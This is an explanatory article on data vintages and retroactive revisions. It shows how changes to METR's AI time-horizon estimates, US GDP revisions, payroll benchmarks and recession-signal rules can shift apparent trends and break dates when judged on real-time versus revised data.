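# Data vintages and retroactive revision in AI trend databases

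## What a data vintage is and how revisions can move a trend

Databases that track progress in artificial intelligence change after publication. METR, a nonprofit research institute, rates AI models by their time horizon, which is the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 138 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised that estimate to 214 minutes and lowered the estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. These revisions increased the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's from about 26 to about 61, although the models were the same. METR had changed its set of test tasks and the software that runs them, and a correction in March 2026 changed the estimates again.

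Statistics offices revise gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, in much the same way, and economists have terms for this. A vintage is the full dataset as it stood on a given day. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) uses the word for the information available at a particular date, and calls a collection of vintages a real-time data set. The reference date is the date or period an observation describes, such as a quarter for GDP or the release day for an AI model. The first release is the first value published for a reference date. Latest-available data are the newest vintage, which includes all revisions so far.

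The notation x(t, v) means the value for reference date t in vintage v. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its value is x(August 2025, v), which is 138 minutes in the December 2025 vintage and 214 minutes in the January 2026 vintage. A revision is the later vintage's value minus the earlier one's, x(t, v′) − x(t, v), which is 76 minutes here. Some revisions reflect new information that nobody could have predicted and others only remove measurement error, but this formula covers both.

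### The revision triangle

A revision triangle is a table with reference dates as rows and vintages as columns. The one below shows invented values for the capability score in a fictional database that opened at the end of quarter 2.

| Reference date | Vintage 2 (end of quarter 2) | Vintage 3 (end of quarter 3) | Vintage 4 (end of quarter 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Quarter 2 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
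| Quarter 3 | – | 15 | 16 |
| Quarter 4 | – | – | 20 |

Each row shows the history of one figure. For example, the value for quarter 1 was 10 in vintage 3 and 8 in vintage 4, a revision of −2. Each column shows the series as it stood on one day, and the last number in each column is a first release. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2008) lays out the table this way. The International Monetary Fund's 2017 manual on quarterly national accounts swaps the rows and columns, with release months as rows, so readers need to check the layout of a published triangle before reading it.

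The three columns show different trends for the same year. In vintage 3, the score rises by 3 and then by 2, which looks like a slowdown. In vintage 4, it rises by 4 every quarter. Someone who recorded only the first release for each quarter would have 10, 12, 15 and 20. Those gains of 2, 3 and 5 show an acceleration that does not appear in any vintage.

How far a set of revisions tilts a fitted line is a matter of arithmetic. If r(t) is the revision at date t and t̄ the average date, the least-squares slope changes by

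Σ (t − t̄)·r(t) / Σ (t − t̄)².

Equal revisions at every date therefore do not change the slope. Revisions that lower early values and raise late ones make it steeper. Between vintages 3 and 4, the revisions to the first three quarters are −2, −1 and +1. The formula gives a slope change of 1.5, which matches the rise from 2.5 to 4 over those quarters, before quarter 4 is included. Trends in AI measures are usually fitted to logarithms, so the effect of a revision depends on its proportional size. On that scale, taking two minutes off GPT-4's horizon is a larger change than taking ten minutes off GPT-5's.

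The effects of revisions need not cancel out over longer spans. Croushore and Stark compared average growth over five-year periods across vintages of US data. Business investment from the end of 1989 to the end of 1994 grew by 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage but by 2.7% in the 1999 vintage, largely because the government had changed its method of adjusting for prices.

A single column also mixes new figures with revised ones. According to the IMF manual, the latest quarter in any release appears for the first time, while older quarters have already been revised several times and are probably more reliable. A recent change in trend is therefore hard to judge, since the evidence for it is in the newest and least settled values.

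Users can see revisions only if somebody keeps the earlier vintages. Tebrake (2019), in *A framework for recording and communicating revisions*, compares keeping them to taking a time-stamped photo of the database after each release. Tebrake also wants each vintage labelled with the kind of revision it made. A Statistics Canada table that Tebrake reproduces shows seven vintages of GDP for November 2018 without such labels, so users cannot tell routine updates from changes of method.

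### Kinds of change in an AI database

The curators of an AI database can alter it in at least six ways.

| Kind of change | What happens | How it can bend a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Late entry | The curators add an observation well after its reference date | A strong model added to an early year lifts the start of the line and flattens it |
| Re-estimation | An existing entry gets a new value, from new evidence or a new method | The line tilts if the new values differ from the old ones more at one end |
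| Reclassification | An entry moves into or out of a group such as "notable" or "frontier" | The group's trend gains or loses a point, though no value has changed |
| Changed inclusion rule | The curators redraw the criterion for a whole group | Many points come or go at once, often from the same period |
| Redating | A value moves to another reference date, or one record splits into several with different dates | Points slide sideways and can carry an apparent break with them |
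| Error correction | A re-estimation removes a mistake | The line tilts if the mistake was larger for strong models than for weak ones |

Tebrake's list of causes of revision in national accounts includes many of the same ones: changes in coverage, accounting rules, methods and source data, and corrections of compilation errors. Late entry fits the list least well, because a model added late creates a new row that is blank in every earlier vintage, while a late survey form changes the number in a row that GDP data always has for that quarter.

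The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was added on June 27, 2025. METR warns that its coverage is incomplete and that it may skip some releases; in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. The effect of a late entry depends on which models the trend line is fitted to. If the line is fitted only to the frontier, meaning the best model so far at each date, a late entry counts only if it beat everything released before it. A strong enough one can also push later models off the frontier. If the line is fitted to all models, every late entry moves it a little.

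One revision can combine several kinds of change. For its January 2026 version, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available and others were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The number of state-of-the-art models fell from 17 to 11. Comparing the old and new trends therefore mixes the effects of new values and a new selection of models, unless the analyst fits both trends only to the models included in both versions.

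Correcting an error can change a trend, even though it only brings the figures closer to what the method should have produced. METR fixed one such error in March 2026. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an unintended penalty in the curve fitting had tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Because the stronger models are mostly newer, the mistake had made growth look steeper than it was.

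### Estimating a break date

A break date is the estimated moment at which a trend's growth rate changed. The simplest model with one break is

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

Here y is usually the logarithm of the measure, t is the date and τ is the break date. Before τ, the last term is zero and the line has slope b. After τ, the slope is b + c, so c is the change in growth. The two pieces meet at τ, so the model allows a bend but no jump. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 / b before the break and ln 2 / (b + c) after it.

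The break date τ is unknown, so the analyst tries many candidates, such as every month in the sample except those near the ends. With τ fixed at a candidate, the model is an ordinary regression with three unknowns, a, b and c. The analyst fits it for each candidate and records the sum of squared errors (SSE). The candidate with the smallest SSE is the estimated break date.

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. The comparison therefore needs a charge for the extra flexibility. Two common choices are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

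AIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln n

where n is the number of observations and k the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. The straight line has two parameters and the broken line four, counting τ. With 17 observations, the broken line must cut the SSE by about 21% to have the lower AIC and by 28% for the lower BIC. With 11 observations the figures are about 30% and 35%. (These are METR's old and new counts of state-of-the-art models.) A database that drops some of its entries can thus turn a supported break into an unsupported one even if the fit improves by the same percentage as before. Both criteria are also rather lenient here, since they charge for τ as a single parameter although it comes from a search over many dates.

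Plotting the SSE against every candidate τ shows how precisely the data determine the date of the break. If the curve has a narrow valley, moving the break by a few months makes the fit much worse. If the curve is flat around its lowest point, many dates fit almost equally well, and which one comes out lowest depends on small random variations in the data. Leaving noise aside, the extra error from a misplaced τ is proportional to c², where c is the change in slope, so halving c makes the valley a quarter as deep.

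In an invented example, y = t² is observed at t = 0, 1, ..., 6. The curve steepens smoothly and has no break. A straight line leaves an SSE of 84. With the observation dates as candidates, the best broken line has τ = 3 and an SSE of 6.5, while τ = 2 and τ = 4 each leave 14. AIC and BIC are both lower for the broken line, so the procedure reports a break at t = 3, the middle of the sample. Lowering the value at t = 4 from 16 to 14 moves the best break to t = 4, with an SSE of 7.9 against 12.2 at t = 3. Lowering the value at t = 2 from 4 to 2 instead moves the break to t = 2. In each case, revising one of the seven values shifts the break by a sixth of the sample period, while the evidence for a bend stays strong.

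AI data series are often short. METR's original 2025 report suggested that growth in time horizons might have sped up in 2024. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* says this was speculative at the time because it rested on only six data points, and takes the January 2026 estimates as confirmation. Even if growth did speed up, six points give little evidence of the month in which it began.

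### Real-time and pseudo-real-time tests

A rule for monitoring a trend, such as an alarm that goes off when the estimated growth rate changes, can be tested by running it on past data. A real-time test runs the rule on each historical vintage in turn, so the input for day v is x(t, v) for every reference date t in vintage v. A pseudo-real-time test cuts off the latest vintage, V, at successive dates, so the input for day v is x(t, V) for all t up to v.

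In the triangle above, suppose the alarm goes off when the latest quarterly gain is smaller than the one before. At the end of quarter 3, the real-time input is 10, 13, 15, so the alarm goes off because the gain fell from 3 to 2. The pseudo-real-time input for the same day is 8, 12, 16, which doesn't trigger the alarm because both gains are 4.

Cutting off the later dates removes later observations but keeps everything that people learned afterwards about the earlier ones. The remaining data still include corrected and re-estimated values, and they reflect today's view of which models were notable or on the frontier. They also include models added late. For example, a test cut off at January 2025 would include DeepSeek-V3, which METR did not add until June. Even a prompt measurement appears too early, because the cut-off treats the result as known on the model's release day, while METR needs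 at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and often publishes well after release.

Economists learned to care about data vintages through a comparison of forecasts. Croushore recalls a paper whose new model beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists. The model had used latest-available data, which the forecasters in the survey never had, and no real-time data set for the United States existed on which to rerun the comparison. Croushore and Stark began building one at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Its vintages begin in November 1965 and record the data as they stood on the 15th of the middle month of each quarter. Collecting the data took eight years, partly because old publications often printed revised figures without saying when the revision had come out.

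Revisions can change the data that go into a model, the coefficients fitted to them and even the choice of model, but these changes do not always matter. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* found that using real-time data made a difference for some forecasting questions, such as how many past values to include, but not for others. An archive of vintages also does not remove every kind of hindsight. If the designer of an alarm chose its threshold after looking at the latest data, a real-time test will still overstate how well the alarm works.

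A real-time test also has to treat one vintage as the truth. Croushore argues that this should usually be an early release, or the last vintage before a major redefinition, rather than the newest, because nobody can foresee a change of definition years ahead. In 2008, for example, the US statistics office was considering whether to count research spending as investment from 2013, and no sensible forecaster would have adjusted for it. In the invented example, the alarm was correct if judged by vintage 3, in which growth had slowed, but false if judged by vintage 4.

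## How US output and employment figures are revised

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes GDP growth for each quarter before much of the source data is available, then revises the figure on a fixed schedule. The advance estimate comes about 30 days after the quarter ends, the second estimate after about 60 days and the third after about 90. An annual update each September revises roughly the last five years, and a comprehensive update about every five years goes further back. According to BEA, the quarterly estimates mostly add source data, annual updates also introduce new estimating methods, and comprehensive updates change definitions and classifications as well.

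### One quarter of GDP and its five estimates

The estimate of US output growth for the second quarter of 2022 has been revised several times. The growth rates below are adjusted for inflation and given as annual rates, meaning the change over a full year if the quarter's pace continued.

| Estimate | Published | Growth, 2022 Q2 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | July 2022 | −0.9% | First release, from incomplete data |
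| Second | August 2022 | −0.6% | More consumer spending and inventories, less home building |
| Third | September 2022 | −0.6% | More consumer spending, offset by other components |
| Comprehensive update | September 2023 | −0.6% | New definitions and source data, new reference year for prices |
| Annual update | September 2024 | +0.3% | Annual surveys and tax data for 2022 |

BEA bases its advance estimate on partial and preliminary data and fills some gaps by projecting trends. A month later it has more complete reports. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary), Second Quarter 2022* (2022) still showed a fall in GDP, the headline measure of output. It also gave the quarter's first figure for gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same output by adding up incomes instead of spending. GDI had grown by 1.4%, and the average of the two measures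 had grown by 0.4%.

BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022) raised consumer spending again but left GDP growth at −0.6%. The comprehensive update a year later (BEA, 2023) also left the quarter's growth rate unchanged, but it revised current-dollar GDP back to 2013 and GDI back to 1979, and moved the reference year for prices from 2012 to 2017. A new reference year changes every constant-dollar level but leaves growth rates essentially unchanged, so the difference between an old level and a new one mostly reflects the change of units.

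The sign finally changed 26 months after the first release. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) incorporated the 2022 results of annual surveys of retailers, wholesalers, service firms and capital spending, along with tabulations of 2022 tax returns. Estimated growth for all of 2022 rose from 1.9% to 2.5%, mainly because consumer spending and business investment were higher than BEA had estimated. The update also reclassified some items and changed some methods. For example, BEA began recording federal aid to troubled pension plans as capital transfers and switched to a different survey for construction by state and local governments.

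This was the only one of the 20 quarters from 2019 to 2023 in which the update changed the direction of growth. The update also made the trend steeper, although BEA's description of the overall picture as little changed is fair for most purposes. The revisions raised current-dollar GDP by 0.1% for 2019 and 2020, 0.4% for 2021, 1.0% for 2022 and 1.3% for 2023. If these percentages are treated as revisions to the logarithm of GDP, the least-squares formula from the previous section gives an increase in trend growth of 0.33 percentage points a year. The update raised real growth from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023 by a similar amount, from 2.2% to 2.5% a year.

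Even the +0.3% figure may be revised again. The 2026 annual update reopened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026 (BEA, 2026). BEA announces this open period in advance, so users know which part of the table may change. However, it may also correct errors outside that period. In the same update, it corrected some industry figures from 2015 to 2018, which did not affect GDP.

### The size of GDP revisions

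The usual summary of revisions is the mean absolute revision, their average size regardless of sign. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, calculated it for real GDP growth from 1999 to 2022. The latest-available figure differed from the advance estimate by an average of 1.21 percentage points, from the second estimate by 1.18 and from the third by 1.19. The third estimate, published two months after the advance estimate, was therefore hardly any closer on average to the latest-available figure.

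The 1.2-point revision of 2022 Q2, from −0.9% to +0.3%, was thus of average size. It attracted notice because it changed a reported contraction into growth. When Fixler and colleagues published their study in August 2024, that quarter had been revised by only 0.3 points. Average revision sizes are also calculated from the data available at one time, so later revisions can change them.

Fixler and colleagues also broke the process into steps, here for GDP growth in current dollars.

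| Step | Mean absolute revision (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Advance to second | 0.47 |
| Second to third | 0.34 |
| Third to first annual | 0.75 |
| First to second annual | 0.73 |
| Second to third annual | 0.55 |
| Third annual to latest | 0.64 |
| Advance to latest, directly | 1.29 |

The sizes of the steps add up to far more than 1.29 because many of the steps cancel. The step size jumps at the first annual estimate because it is the first to use much of the slower source data, and comprehensive updates continue to change figures that have already been through three annual rounds, so the steps do not shrink steadily towards zero. Some steps also reflect new definitions as well as new evidence. Because definitions change on a five-year cycle, new ones enter about a fifth of first annual estimates and about three fifths of third annual estimates.

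Early revisions to GDP have become smaller. BEA's latest assessment (2026) puts the average revision to real growth between the advance and third estimates at 0.52 percentage points for 2000 to 2024, and says that average updates to GDP have more than halved since 2010–2014. Faster source data explain part of the decline. Until 2015, BEA had to project foreign trade and inventories for the last month of each quarter. The Census Bureau then began to send early monthly figures, and the average revision to export growth between the advance and second estimates fell from 1.69 percentage points in 2010–2014 to 0.42 in 2015–2019. A margin of error based on the older period would be too wide for revisions made today in the two months after the advance estimate. Later revisions may not have shrunk as much, because tax records and annual surveys still take a year or more to arrive.

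Revisions to individual quarters also differ a good deal from the average. BEA first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%, then lowered it to 1.6% in its second estimate (2026) and raised it to 2.1% in its third estimate (2026). An analyst who compared only the first and third figures would see a revision of 0.1 points and miss the drop to 1.6%. For the third quarter, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth estimate from 3.4% to 4.3% in one month.

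In the 2024 study, the mean revision to real growth from the advance to the latest estimate was 0.00 percentage points, so upward and downward revisions balanced over the long run. The standard deviation was 1.56 points. If revisions are normally distributed, 90% should lie within about 2.6 points of zero, so an advance estimate of −0.9% was compatible with an eventual figure anywhere from −3.5% to +1.7%.

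BEA also checks whether early estimates tell users the right story. According to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023), they indicate the direction of real GDP correctly 95% of the time, and whether growth is above, near or below trend about 78% of the time. The second percentage matters more to someone watching for a change in trend. Most quarters show growth well above zero, so getting the sign right is the easier test. (The same document gives the average revision from advance to latest as 1.2 points in its text and 1.3 in its table.)

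### Archives that keep the old figures

In Croushore and Stark's quarterly data set at the Philadelphia Fed, the August 15, 2022 snapshot contains the advance estimate for 2022 Q2, −0.9%, because the second estimate had not yet been published. By November 15, the third estimate had replaced the second. The quarterly snapshots therefore omit the second estimate, and a rule tested on them can respond to a revision weeks later than people could have at the time.

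The St. Louis Fed's archive, ALFRED (Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data), tracks revisions at a finer scale, by day. It stores each value with the first and last day it was current, so a user can rebuild a series as it stood on any day. ALFRED opened in 2006 as a companion to FRED, the bank's online database of current values. The archive grew out of saved FRED updates, and for some series the staff added older vintages from printed releases.

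With vintages available, economists could rerun published work on different versions of the data. Croushore and Stark did this for three well-known studies in their 2003 paper, *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists: Does the Data Vintage Matter?* Kydland and Prescott's 1990 description of the business cycle, which measures how variables such as prices move with output, held up across vintages. The choice of vintage had more effect on the results of Hall's 1978 test of whether past information predicts changes in consumer spending, and on those of Blanchard and Quah's 1989 method for splitting movements in output into temporary and permanent ones.

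Amato and Swanson (2001) tested the claim that growth in the money supply helps to predict output. The evidence was reasonably good in revised data but much weaker in the data available to forecasters at the time. Using revised data does not always distort the results, however. Croushore and Evans (2006) estimated the effects of unexpected interest-rate decisions with and without accounting for revisions and got broadly similar answers. Results seem most fragile when they depend on exact timing or on separating a trend from a cycle, as estimates of the output gap do.

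### News and noise

Whether a user should adjust a first release depends on why it will change. Let p be the first release for a quarter and f the figure after revision. Economists distinguish two cases, each with its own regression:

f = α + β·p + e

p = γ + δ·f + u

Under the news hypothesis, the first release p makes the best possible use of what the statistics office knows at the time. The revision f − p then reflects only new information, so nothing known at the time of the first release, including p itself, can predict it. The first regression should therefore give α = 0 and β = 1. Under the noise hypothesis, p equals the revised figure f plus a measurement error unrelated to f, so the second regression should give γ = 0 and δ = 1.

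Suppose revised growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and the first release adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variances are 4 and 1, so β in the first regression is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A first release 5 points above average will on average be revised down by 1 point, so a user should lower it by that amount in advance. Under news, the user should make no adjustment.

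Noise and news also distort trends in opposite ways. Noise makes first releases more volatile than the revised series, so an alarm for trend breaks will tend to go off too often. News makes first releases smoother, because a good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts, so a real change in growth may look too small at first. To correct for revisions, modelers need to know which case applies.

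Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro introduced this comparison in a 1984 study of the Federal Reserve's money stock announcements. They rejected the idea that the preliminary announcements were efficient forecasts of the final figures. The announcements looked more like the final figures plus measurement error, which is the noise case.

Two years later, Mankiw and Shapiro reached the opposite result for gross national product (GNP), the headline measure of output before GDP. The revisions were large but could not be forecast, which is consistent with their being news. If the preliminary estimate showed no growth in a quarter, the 80% confidence range for the final figure was −2.8% to +2.8%. A similar calculation from the standard deviation of 1.56 in BEA's 2024 study gives a range of about ±2.0%, although that study covers a different period and uses a different final figure.

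Later work made the division between money and output less clear. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2005) studied GDP announcements in the G7 countries and found that US revisions were only very slightly predictable, but that information available at the time accounted for about half of the variation in later revisions for Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Aruoba (2008) examined a wider set of US series and found that revisions often had a nonzero mean and were predictable from information available at the first release, both of which are inconsistent with the strict form of the news hypothesis.

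A mean revision of zero, such as BEA reports for real GDP, is therefore weak evidence that revisions are news. The noise in the numerical example above also averages zero, yet anyone who knows the first release can predict part of the revision. As in a real-time test, f should come from a vintage published before any major redefinition.

GDI may help predict revisions to GDP. Nalewaik (2010) found that early GDP estimates tend to move towards GDI as BEA revises them. The second quarter of 2022 fits this pattern well. BEA eventually revised GDP growth to +0.3%, close to the 0.4% average of GDP and GDI growth published in August 2022. The 2023 revisions do not fit. Before the 2024 update, measured GDP for 2023 exceeded GDI by 1.9% of GDP. BEA closed about half of the gap by raising GDI more than GDP. GDP growth for 2023 rose from 2.5% to 2.9%, so lowering the earlier GDP estimate towards GDI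 would have moved it further from the revised figure.

### Payroll benchmark revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of US jobs each month from a survey of employers, the Current Employment Statistics. In an annual benchmark revision, it compares the estimate for March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records and resets the survey's level to match.

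The benchmark revision for March 2025 was unusually large. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) put it at −911,000 jobs, or −0.6%. The final figure, published the following February in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was −862,000, or −0.5%, before seasonal adjustment. Sheehan (2026), in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*, gives the seasonally adjusted figure of −898,000. Over the previous ten years, the average size of the revision had been 0.2% and the largest 0.3%.

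A half-percent error in the number of jobs is small, but it causes a large error in job growth. BLS spreads the difference in equal steps over the months since the previous March, so a shortfall of 862,000 lowers each month's gain by about 72,000 jobs. In the February 2026 jobs report, BLS also recalculated the months after March, and the number of jobs added during 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000, or from nearly 49,000 a month to 15,000. Job growth that was slow in the earlier vintage was close to zero in the new one.

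BLS named two likely causes when it published the preliminary figure. One is response error, in which some employers reported more jobs to the survey than they later did in their tax filings. The other is nonresponse error, which arises when firms that do not answer the survey have different job growth from those that do. New firms are also hard to count because they take time to enter the survey's sample. BLS accounts for them with a statistical model of business openings and closures, which it changed during the pandemic, when past patterns had become a poor guide. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that payroll revisions tend to be small but have grown in recent years. Decker suggests remedies including a better model of openings and closures and more frequent use of benchmark data.

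Part of the benchmark process looks predictable. On the day of the preliminary estimate, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, noted in *Today’s BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* (2025) that final revisions had recently been somewhat less negative than preliminary ones. It expected the same again. The revision did shrink, from −911,000 to −862,000, but EPI was extrapolating from only a few years.

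A data vintage can also omit information that was public at the time. BLS does not change the official series when it announces a preliminary benchmark. A download from December 2025, during the five months between the two figures, therefore still contained the old employment level, although anyone who had read the September release knew that it was probably about 900,000 too high. A real-time test that uses only the archived series gives a rule less information than a careful analyst had. A fair test would also require an archive of announcements.

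The next revision was much smaller. In August 2026, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) put the preliminary revision to March 2026 employment at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%. The estimate for private employment was 178,000 too high, which implies that the estimate for government employment was 99,000 too low. Reuters (2026) read the figures as a sign that job creation, already modest, had been slightly weaker than reported. The official series will not include the revision until February 2027.

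A small annual revision can hide larger changes within the year. Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (2026) puts the revision at an average of only 7,000 jobs a month. Based on separate quarterly data on business employment, however, the firm expects lower job growth in the second and third quarters of 2025 and higher growth in the fourth. These changes could move the apparent date of a slowdown while leaving growth over the year almost unchanged. Spreading the benchmark difference evenly across the months would not, by itself, add this pattern to the official series.

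## Recession signals judged on the data of the day

The accepted dates for US recessions come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. The committee names a peak, when a contraction begins, and a trough, when it ends. It rarely changes a date after announcing it, but its announcements come late. In April 1991 the committee announced that a recession had begun the previous summer. In December 1992 it announced that the same recession had ended in March 1991, a month before the first announcement. Economists have therefore built rules to signal recessions sooner, but several of these worked much better on revised data than on the data available at the time.

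### The composite leading index

The US index of leading economic indicators combines monthly series that tend to turn before the rest of the economy, such as new orders, housing permits, unemployment claims and stock prices. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) show in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* that the index, as it stood in 2003, had turned ahead of every peak and trough in the economy since 1959. Both worked at the Conference Board, the business research group that publishes the index.

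Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested whether the index would have helped a forecaster working at the time. They collected its monthly vintages from December 1968 to 1988. Each vintage started in January 1959 and ended about two months before publication. For each one, they fitted an equation to the data up to that point and used it to forecast industrial production. The index passed the test if forecasts made with it were more accurate than forecasts from an equation that used only past industrial production.

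Diebold and Rudebusch found that the index helped substantially when they used revised data, but that forecasting performance deteriorated substantially with the original vintages. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, summarize the result more bluntly, saying that the index lost all its usefulness and the simpler equation often did best. The test somewhat disadvantaged the index, because the equations used revised figures for past industrial production but unrevised figures for the index.

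The index was revised partly because two of its components arrived too late for the first release. It came out without them and often changed a good deal a month later. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) reports that the index scored 0 out of 100 for revisions. The Commerce Department, which published the index at the time, dropped the two late components in 1989.

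The index's makers also changed its composition for other reasons. The original list of indicators dates from 1938 and had gone through six major revisions by 2003. Each time, the makers recalculated the index's history, so an analyst who looked it up in 1990 saw values for 1969 that nobody had seen in 1969. Croushore argues that the index predicts recessions well in hindsight only because its makers built it to explain the past, and that they changed the method after it failed in real time. Under the 1967 scoring scheme, 40% of a series' score depended on how well it had matched the timing and direction of past business cycles, so a series that had matched them by luck scored as well as one with a lasting connection.

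McGuckin and Ozyildirim reply that most replacements had other causes, such as better source data or discontinued series. They ran a new test on 407 monthly vintages from December 1968 to October 2002, forecasting growth in the coincident index. This index is a broader measure of current activity that combines employment, income, sales and industrial production. Across 36 forecasting equations, adding the revised leading index reduced the average squared error by 34%, while adding the index as published reduced it by 8%, a little under a quarter as much.

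They also recalculated the index on real-time data with two fixed lists of components, one from 1989 and one from 1996. From 1989 to 1996, the old list failed to improve 2 of the 36 equations and the new list failed to improve 4. From 1989 to 2002, the old list failed in 18 and the new list in only 6. If the designers of the 1996 list had merely fitted it to the past, it should have done better than the old list in the years they could see and lost that advantage afterwards, but it did slightly worse in those years and gained its advantage later.

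Heij and colleagues criticize these equations, which McGuckin and Ozyildirim used again in a 2007 paper with Zarnowitz. Most of the equations included some values from months that a forecaster would not yet have seen, and they used revised figures for past activity. Heij and colleagues ran a stricter test on vintages from 1989 to 2009, and it reversed both earlier results. The leading index reduced squared errors by 10–15% for industrial production but did not improve forecasts of the coincident index. The leading index's value in real time seems to depend on the series being forecast and the period, although all three studies found that forecasts looked better on revised data.

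Leading indicators can also give false alarms that have little to do with revisions. In February 2024, with the coincident index at a record high, the Conference Board withdrew a recession warning based on the leading index, according to the investment newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes. Angry Bear's *Rethinking the long leading indicators* (2026) reports that a broad range of indicators gave clear warnings in 2022 and no recession followed. People saw these warnings at the time, so a real-time test would also count them as false alarms.

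### Waiting for a second quarter of GDP

A less ambitious aim is to recognize a recession soon after it has begun. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, describes a rule of this kind that uses only GDP growth. In the quarters that the NBER assigned to recessions, growth averaged −1.2% at an annual rate. In the other quarters it averaged 4.5%. The rule treats each group as a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If 20% of all quarters belong to recessions, the probability that a quarter with growth y is one of them is

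P(recession | y) = 0.2·φ(y; −1.2) / [0.2·φ(y; −1.2) + 0.8·φ(y; 4.5)]

where φ(y; μ) is the height at y of the bell curve with mean μ. Revisions to GDP change this probability directly. For the second quarter of 2022, the first release of −0.9% gives 47% and the revised figure of +0.3% gives 33%.

The full rule also uses information from neighboring quarters. Historically, 95% of expansion quarters were followed by another expansion quarter, and 78% of recession quarters by another recession quarter. Suppose the previous quarter was strong and had a 7.4% chance of belonging to a recession. Before the current quarter's data arrive, its chance of recession is 0.074 × 0.78 + 0.926 × 0.05, or about 10%. This replaces the 20% in the formula, so a weak quarter that follows a strong one gets a lower estimated chance of recession.

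Chauvet and Hamilton introduced the rule in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (2005). They tested it on each vintage in the Philadelphia Fed's archive, re-estimating its parameters each time. The rule was considerably less reliable on these vintages than on revised data, so they recommended waiting one more quarter before judging a quarter. By then, the statistics office has revised the first figure, and the next quarter's growth shows whether the weakness lasted. The rule signals a recession when the probability for the earlier quarter rises above 65% and signals its end when the probability falls below 35%. The gap between the thresholds keeps small changes from switching the signal on and off.

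Hamilton compares the dates of the rule's announcements with those of the committee.

| Turning point, as dated by the NBER | NBER announcement | Rule's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, 1980 Q1 | June 1980 | November 1979 |
| Trough, 1980 Q3 | July 1981 | May 1981 |
| Peak, 1981 Q3 | January 1982 | February 1982 |
| Trough, 1982 Q4 | July 1983 | August 1983 |
| Peak, 1990 Q3 | April 1991 | February 1991 |
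| Trough, 1991 Q1 | December 1992 | February 1993 |
| Peak, 2001 Q1 | November 2001 | February 2002 |
| Trough, 2001 Q4 | July 2003 | August 2002 |
| Peak, 2007 Q4 | December 2008 | January 2009 |

Hamilton began publishing the rule's results in July 2005, so only the last of these announcements was made live, and the others come from real-time tests on old vintages. In seven of the nine cases, the rule's announcement fell within three months of the committee's, so it was hardly faster. Its seven-month lead in 1979 is also a doubtful success, because the rule announced a recession in November, before the peak that the committee later placed in the first quarter of 1980.

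The 2001 recession shows why recessions are hard to identify from early data. In the GDP figures of October 2002, output falls for three quarters in a row, a clear sign of recession. In the figures published on January 30, 2002, after the recession had ended, the signal for the same quarters was much less clear.

In October 2008, the published figures still showed GDP growing 0.9% in the first quarter and 2.8% in the second, and the rule gave a recession probability of 46.9%. After GDP fell by 3.9% in the fourth quarter, the probability rose to 88.4%, and the rule then signaled that a recession had begun in the last quarter of 2007. A related model by Nalewaik, which also uses gross domestic income, had given a strong signal by September 2008, but Hamilton considers it less reliable for some earlier recessions.

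### Four monthly indicators

Chauvet and Piger's *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods* (2008) tested two methods on vintages of monthly data for employment, industrial production, sales and personal income. The first method finds local highs and lows in each series, then looks for the dates on which the series agree best. The second, a Markov-switching model, assumes that all four series reflect a hidden state of the economy that switches between expansion and recession, and it estimates the probability of recession in each month. In these tests, both methods identified troughs sooner than the NBER's dating committee had, and the Markov-switching model did so without false alarms.

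Chauvet and Piger's rule signals a recession only after the model's recession probability has exceeded 80% for three consecutive months, and a recovery only after three months below 20%.

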